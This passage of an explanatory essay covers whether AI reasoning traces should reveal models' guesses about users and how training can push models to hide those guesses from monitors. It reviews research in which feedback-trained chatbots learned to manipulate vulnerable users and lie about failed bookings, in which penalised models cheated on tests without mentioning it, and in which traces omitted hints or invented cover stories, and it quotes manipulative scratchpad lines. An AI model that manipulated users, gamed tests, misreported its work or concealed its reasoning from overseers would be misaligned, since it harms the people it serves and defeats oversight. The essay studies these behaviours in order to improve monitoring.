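Participants were usually more interested than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and one compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.2 for intrusive inferences that didn't surprise them. One woman, reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to work it out from her earlier chats.

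Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate, and about one in 11 of these made them uncomfortable. Of the roughly 34 they rated inaccurate, 22 made them uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. The woman who read about her isolation also found that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request, and wished she could reply, "chat, you're wrong." Some people may have rated an inference as wrong because they disliked it, but errors seem to be a major source of discomfort.

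These results may make displayed inferences look more welcome than they would be in a real product. The participants had signed up to read inferences about themselves, so they were less likely to be surprised than someone who had only asked a model to write a resignation letter. None of the examples Monteiro and colleagues describe accuses anyone of bad faith, either. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which users read a model's suspicions about their motives. The nearest comparison is probably patients reading their clinicians' notes.

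Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inferences, averaging 3.8 for the AI company itself, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf. Many users might accept a company's own monitor reading guesses about them, but Monteiro and colleagues asked only about using the inferences to improve conversations, not about monitoring.

### What users were thinking and what models guessed

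Users' reactions seem to depend heavily on whether an inference is right, but ordinary chat logs can't show this because they don't record what users were thinking. Jin and colleagues therefore asked 1,058 people to write down their thoughts as they chatted. Each person chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each, working with one of 20 models. Buttons under each message and reply let participants note why they sent the message and how they reacted to the reply, including where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The model never saw these notes, and participants saw only its final answers, not its traces. The researchers collected 10,174 notes, most of them just a few words long.

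They then tested whether three leading models of the time (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) could guess the reasons and reactions people had written. To guess a reason, a model read the conversation up to and including the message in question. To guess a reaction, it read the conversation up to the reply, plus the user's next message if there was one. It had to give each guess in one sentence, from the user's point of view.

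A model from a different company scored how well each guess matched the user's note, from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the guess contradicted the note or had no meaningful overlap with it, a 3 meant that it captured part of the note but missed the main point, and a 5 meant that it had the same meaning. Guesses about why users had sent a message averaged 2.93, with little difference between the three models. The models were worse at guessing how users had taken a reply, averaging 2.54 even with the user's next message to help them. Gemini scored highest on these guesses at 2.87, and GPT-5.4 scored lowest at 2.36.

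In one conversation, a user on their way to the gym asked a chatbot for a quick meal. It suggested bowls of chicken and microwaveable rice, listed the nutrients and offered to adapt the recipe for someone without a microwave. The user said they didn't have one and asked for other suggestions. GPT-5.4 guessed that they were partly dissatisfied because the main suggestion didn't work for them, but their note began with "Wow" and praised the answer for its detail and organisation, so the guess scored 1.

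This mistake would be hard for a monitor to catch. If GPT-5.4 had written in a trace that the user was unhappy with the recipe, anyone reading the conversation would probably have agreed, and only the user knew otherwise.

Jin and colleagues also scored how much of each note the user's message had already conveyed. For reasons, the average was 3.22, slightly higher than for the models' guesses. The two scales are worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models added little to what the user had already said. For reactions, the users' next messages scored only 2.00, so the models inferred a little from the context.

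The low scores may exaggerate how badly models read people. Someone can have several reasons for sending a message and write down only one, so a guess that names another real reason would score poorly. A model limited to one sentence also can't list alternatives, as it can in a trace. The study had no human guessers, so we can't tell whether a friend reading the same chat would have done better.

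Other features of the study may have made the task easier. Jin and colleagues warn that people who know they will have to explain themselves may form clearer intentions than usual. The notes also contain only what people were aware of and willing to write down, so someone resigning out of spite might not say so. Most of the notes were about the task, and 72% of the reactions were simple approval. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how well models detect distress, illness or bad faith, and no reason to expect better results on those harder questions.

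These scores seem hard to reconcile with the 77.2% of inferences that participants in the ChatGPT study rated as accurate, but those participants read each inference before judging it. Agreeing with a plausible description of yourself is easier than writing the same one independently. The tool could also infer lasting traits and interests from a person's whole history. Guessing why someone wants a resignation letter at 3 a.m. means inferring one motive from one conversation, which is much closer to what Jin and colleagues tested.

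### Whether users can correct a wrong guess

If models often misread users in ways that only the users can detect, that is a good reason to show them the guesses. A model also performs better when it has access to what the user is thinking. Jin and colleagues had the same three models predict users' next messages. The average similarity to the real messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100 when the models could also read the users' notes.

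One user asked what to do in Paris, received a long five-day itinerary and privately noted that it was overwhelming. Models that saw the note all predicted that the user would next ask for a few top activities, which the user did. Models that didn't see it predicted other messages, such as a question about the best time of year to visit.

In that experiment, the researchers gave the models the user's thoughts. But a displayed guess helps only if the user notices an error and points it out, and people often keep their objections to themselves. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes but only 450 in the messages from the same conversations. A visible guess might encourage more people to speak up by giving them something specific to disagree with, but they might equally let it pass, as many in the study did with disappointing answers.

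The participants who saw supportive or expertise thinking couldn't reply to it, so that experiment can't show which is more likely. Cox and colleagues do cite an experiment by Pang and colleagues in which people could inspect and edit a model's reasoning while making a decision, which made them feel more in control and more aware of the model's assumptions. An edit button therefore seems more promising than a read-only panel, although those assumptions were about the decision, not the user's character.

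Users also have to find the model's guess about them, and a single wrong sentence is easy to miss in thousands of words about a spreadsheet. In *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 18 people understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less effort, when they could explore it as a labelled diagram than when they had to read the raw trace. But the diagram depends on another model's labels and summaries, so it could misstate a guess, as a thought summary can.

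The strongest argument against showing guesses is that people may believe them. Expertise thinking raised trust even though the instructions behind the advice were no better. Cox and colleagues also cite an experiment on loan decisions in which a chatbot that explained its reasoning in conversation improved people's understanding but made them rely too heavily on its recommendations. If displayed reasoning makes a chatbot seem more authoritative, users may also be more likely to believe its wrong guesses about them.

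How much harm this does depends on what the guess is about. A user who reads that they want a short, neutral letter knows at once whether that is true. They also usually know whether they are resigning to punish their manager, so the suspicion may offend them but is unlikely to convince them. Guesses about competence or mental health are more dangerous, because people can't easily check or correct them. Someone who has slept badly for a week and reads "The user may be losing touch with reality" might start to believe it.

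The developers who wanted Gemini's candid traces back had less reason to worry about this, because they could test a criticism by running their code. For ordinary users, the evidence supports showing the model's guesses about the task, worded tentatively and easy to change before the model answers. It gives much less support for showing guesses about the user's character or state of mind.

An experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could use the habit-and-feelings design but show each participant a guess about themselves, make half of the guesses wrong on purpose, and let people reply. If participants described themselves before and after, researchers could measure how often people corrected a wrong guess and how often they came to believe it. An ethics board would probably insist on excluding people with serious mental health problems, as Schmidmaier and colleagues tried to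 do, although a wrong guess might hurt those people most.

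## An experiment in which a model learned to pick out vulnerable users

The evidence on how people react to guesses about themselves gives a company good reason to hide the most personal ones from users. The model may still need to write them, because a monitor may need them to discover that a model is taking advantage of someone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how this could happen. Chatbots trained to win users' approval learned to manipulate the people who were easiest to influence while behaving well with everyone else.

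### Training for a thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. They put it in four settings. In the first, it was a therapy chatbot for people tempted by things like gambling, drugs or theft. In the second, it booked tickets, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. In the third, it advised people who were unsure whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, it discussed politics with people who had strong views.

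A second copy of Llama, rather than real people, played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10 (GPT-4o-mini did this in the setting about risky choices). The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

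The ratings overcame the safety training. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging users to do whatever tempted them. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit mentioned taking medication from work to sell, the chatbot called her plan "a clever one" and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk people out of their trips. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times Llama's size.

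### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so they split the therapy users into two groups. Each message in this setting came with notes on the user, as if from earlier conversations. Users in one group were described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The notes for the other group described people who made their own decisions, and these users rewarded advice to stop.

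Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and give everyone else proper advice. This approach earned the most approval possible. Williams and colleagues argue that the result therefore matters as long as at least a small minority of real people reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

The notes made targeting easy because they practically labelled the vulnerable users. Further tests, in which half of the users were vulnerable, removed the label. In one, the only difference was that the notes linked vulnerable users with red and the others with blue. The model learned to target people by colour faster than it had when the notes called them gullible. In another test, there were no notes and both groups opened with the same messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved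 harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original, probably because nothing in the questions indicated that the user was vulnerable. Mixing safety examples into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking chatbot switched from lying about bookings to steering people away from them, which is harder to detect.

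### What the model wrote about Pedro

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, so Williams and colleagues gave a trained version a scratchpad and told it to plan its replies there. During training, it had not used a scratchpad, and 10% of its users had been vulnerable. The researchers compared what it wrote about two versions of a fictional user named Pedro, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking a little to get through the week.

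When the notes described Pedro as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy" and told him to take a small hit. When the notes described him as willing to examine what addiction had done to his family, it planned to remind him of the consequences of relapsing and suggested exercise or meditation. Anyone who saw the harmful reply would know it was terrible advice, but the scratchpad also showed which fact about Pedro the model had used, so a developer would know what to look for in other conversations.

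The model often wrote openly about influencing users, but it almost always described this as being for their own good. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because training had rewarded the harmful advice and the model then produced justifications for it. In a rare exception, it wrote that it wanted to "further exploit Micah's vulnerabilities", referring to a user.

These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the model mentioned a user's vulnerability. Milder instructions produced vague reasoning, so Williams and colleagues told the model to keep asking itself why it had each goal. The model may have invented some motives to satisfy that instruction, and they warn that the scratchpad may not show its true reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) later found motivated reasoning in models trained to reason, and reading it could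 lead a monitor to approve an answer it would otherwise have flagged.

### "This user is easily swayed"

Suppose someone asks a chatbot at 3 a.m. whether to send their resignation letter. Here are two invented traces:

- "This user is easily swayed. I'll give the reasons to wait as well as the reasons to go, and leave the decision to them."
- "This user is easily swayed. If I call the letter brave, they'll send it tonight and thank me for my support."

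The user would probably resent the opening sentence in either trace, even though it makes the model careful about its influence in one and gives it a way to win approval in the other. A monitor that flagged every mention of a suggestible user would wrongly flag the careful model. But if the company removed the sentence from both traces, the manipulative one would contain only a plan to praise a letter, which looks like ordinary encouragement.

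Williams and colleagues had the model respond 20 times to Micah asking whether he should use methamphetamine. According to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him, and he tended to treat the chatbot's words as absolute truth. The model recommended the drug 19 times. In the scratchpad for one of those answers, it gave his trust as a reason to persuade him. In the only scratchpad that led to good advice, it also noted his trust, and concluded that it should guide him towards what was best for him.

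The model's stated intentions don't reliably distinguish the two cases. In another harmful scratchpad, it wrote that taking the drug was in Micah's "best interests". A monitor therefore has to read the inference together with the advice that follows.

Training can also change how a model uses an inference. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling users gullible may have made the model more careful with them at first, which would explain why it learned to target people faster by colour than by gullibility. If so, the model first took gullibility as a reason to protect users, then learned to exploit it.

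### Whether a written thought changes the answer

Reading a model's inference alongside its reply is useful only if what the model writes in its trace can affect its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the models included the obvious choice, such as Einstein, more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a thought into the trace, written as if it were the model's own, that it must leave Einstein out because he was human and it hated humans. After such insertions, DeepSeek-R1 included the obvious choice 26.4% of the time, and the two Qwen3 models did so about 8% of the time.

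A sentence in a trace can therefore have a large effect. But the inserted thoughts were commands, and a passing guess such as "they may be upset" would probably have a smaller effect.

When Hao and colleagues asked why the obvious choice was missing, the models rarely gave the real reason. R1 did so 5.1% of the time, the larger Qwen3 model 17.9% and the smaller one 1.0%. They usually made up another explanation, such as an aim to cover a range of fields. All three gave the real reason more often when the inserted reason was milder, and the larger Qwen3 model then did so 70.9% of the time.

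This matters when users who can't see the trace ask the model what it assumed about them, because it may invent an answer, especially if the assumption was unflattering. A monitor that can read the trace has a better chance of finding out. In one sample conversation, R1 recalled the hateful reason in its trace, planned an academic-sounding excuse and added that "the user must never know". Its instructions had said that users couldn't see its reasoning, which may have encouraged the secrecy. In another sample with the same instructions, R1's trace described the omission as intentionally provocative, and a monitor might not have recognised this as a cover story.

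### What traces leave out

Hao and colleagues knew what the traces contained because they had put it there. A monitor's usefulness also depends on how often a model writes down what influences it. For example, after ordinary training on user ratings, the booking chatbot planned in one scratchpad to reply "without mentioning the error", which a monitor could catch. After training with the filter, the chatbot didn't refer to the error in its scratchpad for the same conversation, and planned to suggest other dates or destinations.

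In 2025, Anthropic measured such omissions by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, including one presented as coming from unauthorised access to a system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Anthropic also rewarded models for following incorrect hints. The models learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of traces.

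The models weren't leaving out hints to save space, since the traces that omitted them were longer on average. Training Claude on harder maths and coding problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic points out that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, so models might mention more of what they relied on in harder tasks.

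Later work suggests that models disclose some kinds of influence more readily than others. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that open-weight models were fairly open about following hints that invited them to agree with someone, but tended not to disclose their use of unethical hints. The answer almost never acknowledged a hint that the trace had left out, so the trace is still the better place to look for signs of influence. In a review of earlier research, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

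### Beliefs about users that models don't write down

In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models mention the user's identity when it affects their behaviour. They gave recent Claude models 280 user identities through email addresses and memory files like those in Claude Code. The identities included well-known people in AI, celebrities and ordinary Americans.

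Most differences in Claude's behaviour were small, but it treated a few people noticeably differently. On borderline requests, Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to be suspicious of Anthropic's Amanda Askell than of an ordinary user, and 14 points more likely to be suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models.

Claude rarely mentioned recognising the user in its reasoning. Another model checked for explicit remarks about this and found them in 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%. Zhong and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning, so the summariser may have removed some of these remarks. But one effect, a drop in Claude's confidence about how it would behave, persisted with reasoning switched off, so it can't have depended entirely on anything in a trace.

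The researchers also compared 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, mentioned recognising the user in 64% of its traces, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in less than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among newer models, at 63%.

Recognising a name takes few steps, so a model can easily do it without writing anything. The same may be true of many other guesses about users.

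Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found beliefs about users in the internal activity of three small open-weight models. They had each model answer multiple-choice questions about the user in thousands of conversations, on topics such as mood, intent and trust in AI. They then learned to read and change those beliefs inside the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the inferred intent from adversarial to benign reduced refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Changing the inferred gender had about as much effect as a random change.

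In all three models, the difference between adversarial and benign users looked much like the difference between users who were sceptical of AI and users who trusted it. If larger models share this pattern, they might treat someone who questions their reliability a little more like an attacker, without writing anything about it. By default, the models also assumed that a user was male, European, middle-income and well-meaning, though they were confident only about the good intentions. Assumptions that a model makes about nearly everyone are unlikely to appear in its reasoning trace.

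Monitors could read this internal activity too. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) used it to detect traces that justified a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Detectors that read the activity just before the model began its trace performed about as well as a GPT-5-nano monitor that read the whole trace, and detectors that read it at the end of the trace performed better. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger monitor might close the gap. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of hosted chatbots don't have.

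### What a monitor can conclude

If a trace contains "This user is easily swayed", the monitor can tell that the model made this guess and had it in context when it wrote the reply, but not whether the guess is right or affected the reply. A company can test for an effect by removing the sentence and having the model answer many times. If the model presses the user to resign only when the sentence is there, the sentence affects the reply. If the replies stay the same, the model may have ignored the guess, or it may still hold the belief internally without the sentence.

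The absence of such a sentence establishes much less. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 50% chance that a guess about the user influenced a reply, and then finds no such guess in the trace. If the model writes down 25% of the guesses it uses, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, the chance falls only to 43%. If it writes down 2%, the chance stays above 49%. It would have to write down 90% for the chance to fall to 9%. (These figures assume that the model never writes down a guess it doesn't use.)

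A monitor can also look for hidden influences by sending the same request from different users and comparing the replies, as Williams et al. and Zhong et al. both did. This works even if the trace doesn't mention the influence, but only for differences that someone thinks to test. Few people would think to compare users who like red with users who like blue, but a single line in a trace, such as "He likes red, so I'll encourage him", would give them a reason to.

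## What happens when training makes reasoning presentable

A monitor can find a line like "He likes red, so I'll encourage him" only if the model still writes it. A company that shows traces to users has a reason to train the model not to write such lines, because users would resent them most. In March 2025, OpenAI published an experiment that tested the effect of penalising the contents of a trace during training. The experiment dealt with cheating at programming tasks, but it seems to be the closest test of what would happen to remarks about users.

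### A penalty on talk of cheating

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a reasoning model in the same class as o1 received partly written programs and had to make them pass all their unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code does what it should. The model sometimes subverted the tests instead of writing working code, and its traces often made this explicit with phrases like "Let's hack".

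OpenAI used GPT-4o with a simple prompt as the monitor. One version received only the model's actions, such as its edits to files, and another also received the trace. The version with the trace was far more effective and missed almost nothing that the other version detected.

OpenAI then trained a model that lost reward whenever its trace triggered the monitor. This model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor detected almost none of its remaining cheating. A sample trace from the unpenalised model includes an explicit plan to skip every test. The penalised model's sample begins "Nothing problematic here" and discusses possible causes of a bug, and then the model changes a test so that it passes regardless of the code.

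In this part of the experiment, the monitor could see only the trace. A monitor that also saw the edited test might well have caught the cheating, so a company that watches a model's actions closely would lose less than the result suggests. But when a model makes guesses about a user, the only action to watch is usually its reply, which can be courteous whatever the model has inferred.

OpenAI recommended that companies avoid strong training pressure on the traces of their most capable models. It said light pressure might improve a model, but it would be hard to tell when the model had started hiding its intent. For companies that wanted to show users acceptable traces, it suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean them up.

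### Whether remarks about users would go the same way

Applying this result to remarks about users is an extrapolation. Nobody seems to have penalised such remarks in training and then checked whether the model's replies still depended on what it had inferred.

The general mechanism would be the same, though. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to come before a high reward. In OpenAI's experiment, the model earned a reward when its cheating made the tests pass but lost some of that reward if it wrote about the cheating, so it got the most reward by cheating without writing about it.

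Penalizing a model for writing down a guess about the user can hide the guess without removing it, if the guess helps the model write better answers. For example, a model helping with a resignation letter at 3 a.m. may guess that the user is acting on impulse and suggest rereading the letter in the morning. The people who rate its answers may like that advice. If training penalizes the sentence that states the guess, the model does best by dropping the sentence but keeping the guess and the advice. A suspicion that the user is acting out of spite brings no reward if it doesn't change the letter, so training might remove it altogether. The guesses most likely to survive unwritten are the ones that change replies, which are also the ones a monitor most needs to see.

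A guess about the user may also be easier to hide than a plan to cheat. Claude mostly doesn't mention it when it recognizes well-known users, which suggests this. In OpenAI's December 2025 tests, most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, but scores were very low on a test of whether a monitor could spot reasoning about pleasing the user. Models were already writing little of this reasoning down, even without being penalized for it.

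The outlook is better for suspicion than for cheating, because cheating earned a reward directly and no company rewards suspicion for its own sake. If training penalized cold or grudging answers, a model might really become less suspicious. But the training on answers would have caused that change, and penalizing the trace as well would only have added the risk of the model hiding its suspicion.

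OpenAI argues that ordinary training teaches a reasoning model that the trace is "a private space where it can think whatever it wants". Punishing rudeness there may also make the model guarded about other things that a grader could dislike. Korbak and colleagues include training against offensive content among the methods that could make traces less faithful, but they would accept a small loss of monitorability if it made a model dramatically safer. Sparing users' feelings is a weaker justification for that loss.

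### Tone and intentions

Some remarks are offensive only because of their tone. Training could change "Seriously? They can't even write a resignation letter" to "The user needs help with a basic letter", and a monitor would lose little information besides the model's contempt. But "They might be resigning to punish their manager" is offensive because of what it claims, so training could only make it inoffensive by removing or blurring the claim. Penalizing tone should therefore be less dangerous than penalizing statements about the user's or the model's intentions.

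Some evidence suggests that changing the style of a trace and leaving things out of it are separate abilities. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, gave twelve models instructions about how to write their traces. Six of the instructions changed the style or added something, such as writing in capitals or numbering each sentence. The other two told the model to leave out a certain word or the first person. Models that did well on one style or addition task tended to do well on the others (an average rank correlation of 0.61), and performance on the two omission tasks was also correlated (0.74). The average correlation between the two groups of tasks was slightly negative (−0.29).

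In one test, a monitor had to identify from the trace which physics theorems a model had used. Models that were better at omission tended to be harder to monitor here, with correlations of −0.55 for leaving out a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person. The correlations for the six style and addition tasks were all positive.

This supports penalising tone only modestly. The pattern didn't hold in every test, and there were only twelve models. Van Deventer and colleagues also measured how models follow instructions rather than how they respond to penalties, and writing in capitals is very different from writing politely.

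In practice, a grader told to penalise rudeness might sometimes penalise a statement like "The user seems to be lying about their qualifications." The penalty would then discourage the inference as well as the tone, and the model could avoid it most simply by leaving the inference out. Polite wording can also become too vague to be useful to a monitor, as in "The user's situation may be complicated."

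*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that training pressure need not ruin a trace. It proposes rewarding traces for how much they reveal about the output. If X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output, the quantity to increase is the mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. If Y is the property of the output that a monitor is looking for, such as manipulation, this quantity has two parts:

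I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part is what the trace reveals about manipulation, and the second is what it reveals about the rest of the output. The total could rise through the second part alone, so the reward doesn't guarantee that manipulation becomes easier to detect. The paper gets a stronger result by assuming that training only adds relevant information to the trace. Under that assumption, no property can become harder to monitor, and at least one must become easier.

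That assumption could easily fail here, because a penalty on rudeness is meant to remove text. The reward would still help. A guess that changes the letter helps predict the letter, so the model would lose some reward by dropping it. The model could drop a pointless insult, which predicts very little.

A company that only wants a better tone can still leave the trace alone and use a summariser, despite the risk of distortion.

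### Graders that saw traces by mistake

Two companies meant to keep traces hidden from their graders but failed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to Claude Mythos Preview's traces in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error affected office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and maths tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

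In some cases, the preference models that score Claude's responses also received its reasoning traces, which may have put that reasoning under the kind of training pressure that OpenAI ruled out for o1.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep things out of its trace. One test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task and checks whether a monitor notices. In runs with long traces, earlier models completed the side task undetected about 0% of the time, compared with about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the error may not have caused the increase.

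*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes two earlier cases. A separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of its training. Opus 4's traces had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood thinks these incidents matter more as evidence about Anthropic's procedures than for their effect on today's models. It estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a process to prevent most such errors should have taken a couple of weeks.

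Redwood suggests that someone could have read 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If the larger error affected 8% of episodes, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI then found that it had made the same mistake. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found that traces had been graded during the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

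Redwood Research reviewed a draft and mostly agreed. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. Letting a grader see the trace made no easily measured difference to its scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added.

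The remaining concern is mainly about things models rarely write. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and a grader that penalizes only those. That would be about 15 of every million traces. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing its overall monitorability score. Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed talk of this or something similarly worrying.

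OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces, mostly using more samples than in the accidents, and several properties of the traces did not change. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident a trace sounds, but thinks other properties could change much faster.

Hostile guesses about users could be among them. They may be rare, and a grader meant to judge the answer could easily penalize a trace that insults the user. Neither company has reported checking whether such guesses became less common, and if they did, the model would simply have seemed more polite.

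### Telling a model not to speculate

A company could add an instruction such as "Do not speculate about the user's motives" instead of changing the training, but most models at present would probably not follow it. In its March 2026 study, OpenAI took problems from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the trace to each, such as to avoid certain keywords. The 13 models it tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply, and still did not comply afterward. In *ReasonIF* (2025), the best open-weight model tested followed fewer than 25% of such instructions, and compliance fell as the problems got harder.

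The instruction could make things worse for the user. A model might write, "I've been told not to speculate about the user's motives, but they may be resigning out of spite." The user would then read both the suspicion and the rule against it. Anthropic's long conversation reminder similarly led Claude to mention psychosis in its thinking.

This lack of control may not last. On Van Deventer and colleagues' eight instructions, GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, had an average compliance score of 50%, compared with about 8% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for OLMo-3.1-32B. They also found that low scores result partly from habit. Qwen and OLMo begin almost every trace with "Okay", so they break an instruction to write in capitals at the first word. Leaving out a guess about the user doesn't require an unusual opening, so these tests may understate how well models could do it.

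The effect of training on control is also unclear. In March, OpenAI found that one small open-weight model's control score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning can also increase control.

If models do learn to follow the instruction, a trace without guesses will be as ambiguous as it would be after a penalty. But an instruction is easier to undo, because the company can delete it and compare the results. Better still, the company could give an instruction about the answer, such as "Don't make the letter colder because of a motive the user hasn't mentioned." The model can still write down the guess, and a monitor can check whether the model followed the instruction.

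Monitoring can also include follow-up questions. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after they had answered. Monitoring improved more when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question than when it could read only the reply. A company could use the same method to ask whether a guess about the user had changed the answer. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and the method depends on traces that no one has trained to look good.

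### How training on answers reaches the trace

Training on final answers can change the reasoning trace even if no grader sees the trace and no instruction mentions it. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT (research note)* calls this "feedback spillover" and demonstrates it with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector, and it lost reward if its answer contained the word "detector". The word also became rarer in the reasoning trace, and disappeared in some runs, although it was relevant to the puzzle and carried no penalty there.

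The model could solve another puzzle only by cheating, either by reading the correct answer in the file that checked its work or by altering that file. A judge model penalised it when its output mentioned reading the file. The model then mentioned this less in its trace too, and in most runs of the task it wrote that it couldn't read the file while it was reading it. Its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. That gap may shrink with more training, since a training run four times as long had a success rate of 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% for the shorter runs.

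Spillover can happen in two ways. Korbak and colleagues point out that many of the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both the trace and the answer, so a change made for one can affect the other. According to the research note, the answer also depends on the trace before it, so a trace that avoids a subject is more likely to lead to an answer that avoids it. If that answer receives a high reward, training makes similar traces more likely as well.

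Companies train models to give courteous answers that assume users mean well. Spillover from this training could make traces more polite about users too, without anyone intending it. Kind traces might then come from a model that has come to judge users charitably, or from one that still has suspicions but has learned not to write them anywhere. But the experiments used a very small model and artificial puzzles, so the effect in commercial models may be weaker or stronger.

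Anthropic thinks something similar may have happened to Mythos Preview. The model occasionally writes thinking-like text in its replies, and training on those replies may make its real thinking more "user-friendly" and less likely to mention secrets. Anthropic also began the model's training with traces from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, so Mythos Preview could have inherited a habit of leaving things out.

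Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He attributes much of the difference to Anthropic's training, mainly to the overlap between thinking and replies rather than to accidental grading of the reasoning. Redwood's review of OpenAI's case likewise says that spillover and training on earlier models' outputs may have done more harm than the accidental grading. So even if a company never grades the trace, training could still produce one that hides what the model thinks of its users.

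### One model to reason and another to write

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, proposed dividing the work between two models, which the research note calls the "mind" and the "face". The mind reasons and reaches a conclusion. The face reads the reasoning and writes the answer the user sees. The company trains the face to be tactful and leaves the mind's trace alone.

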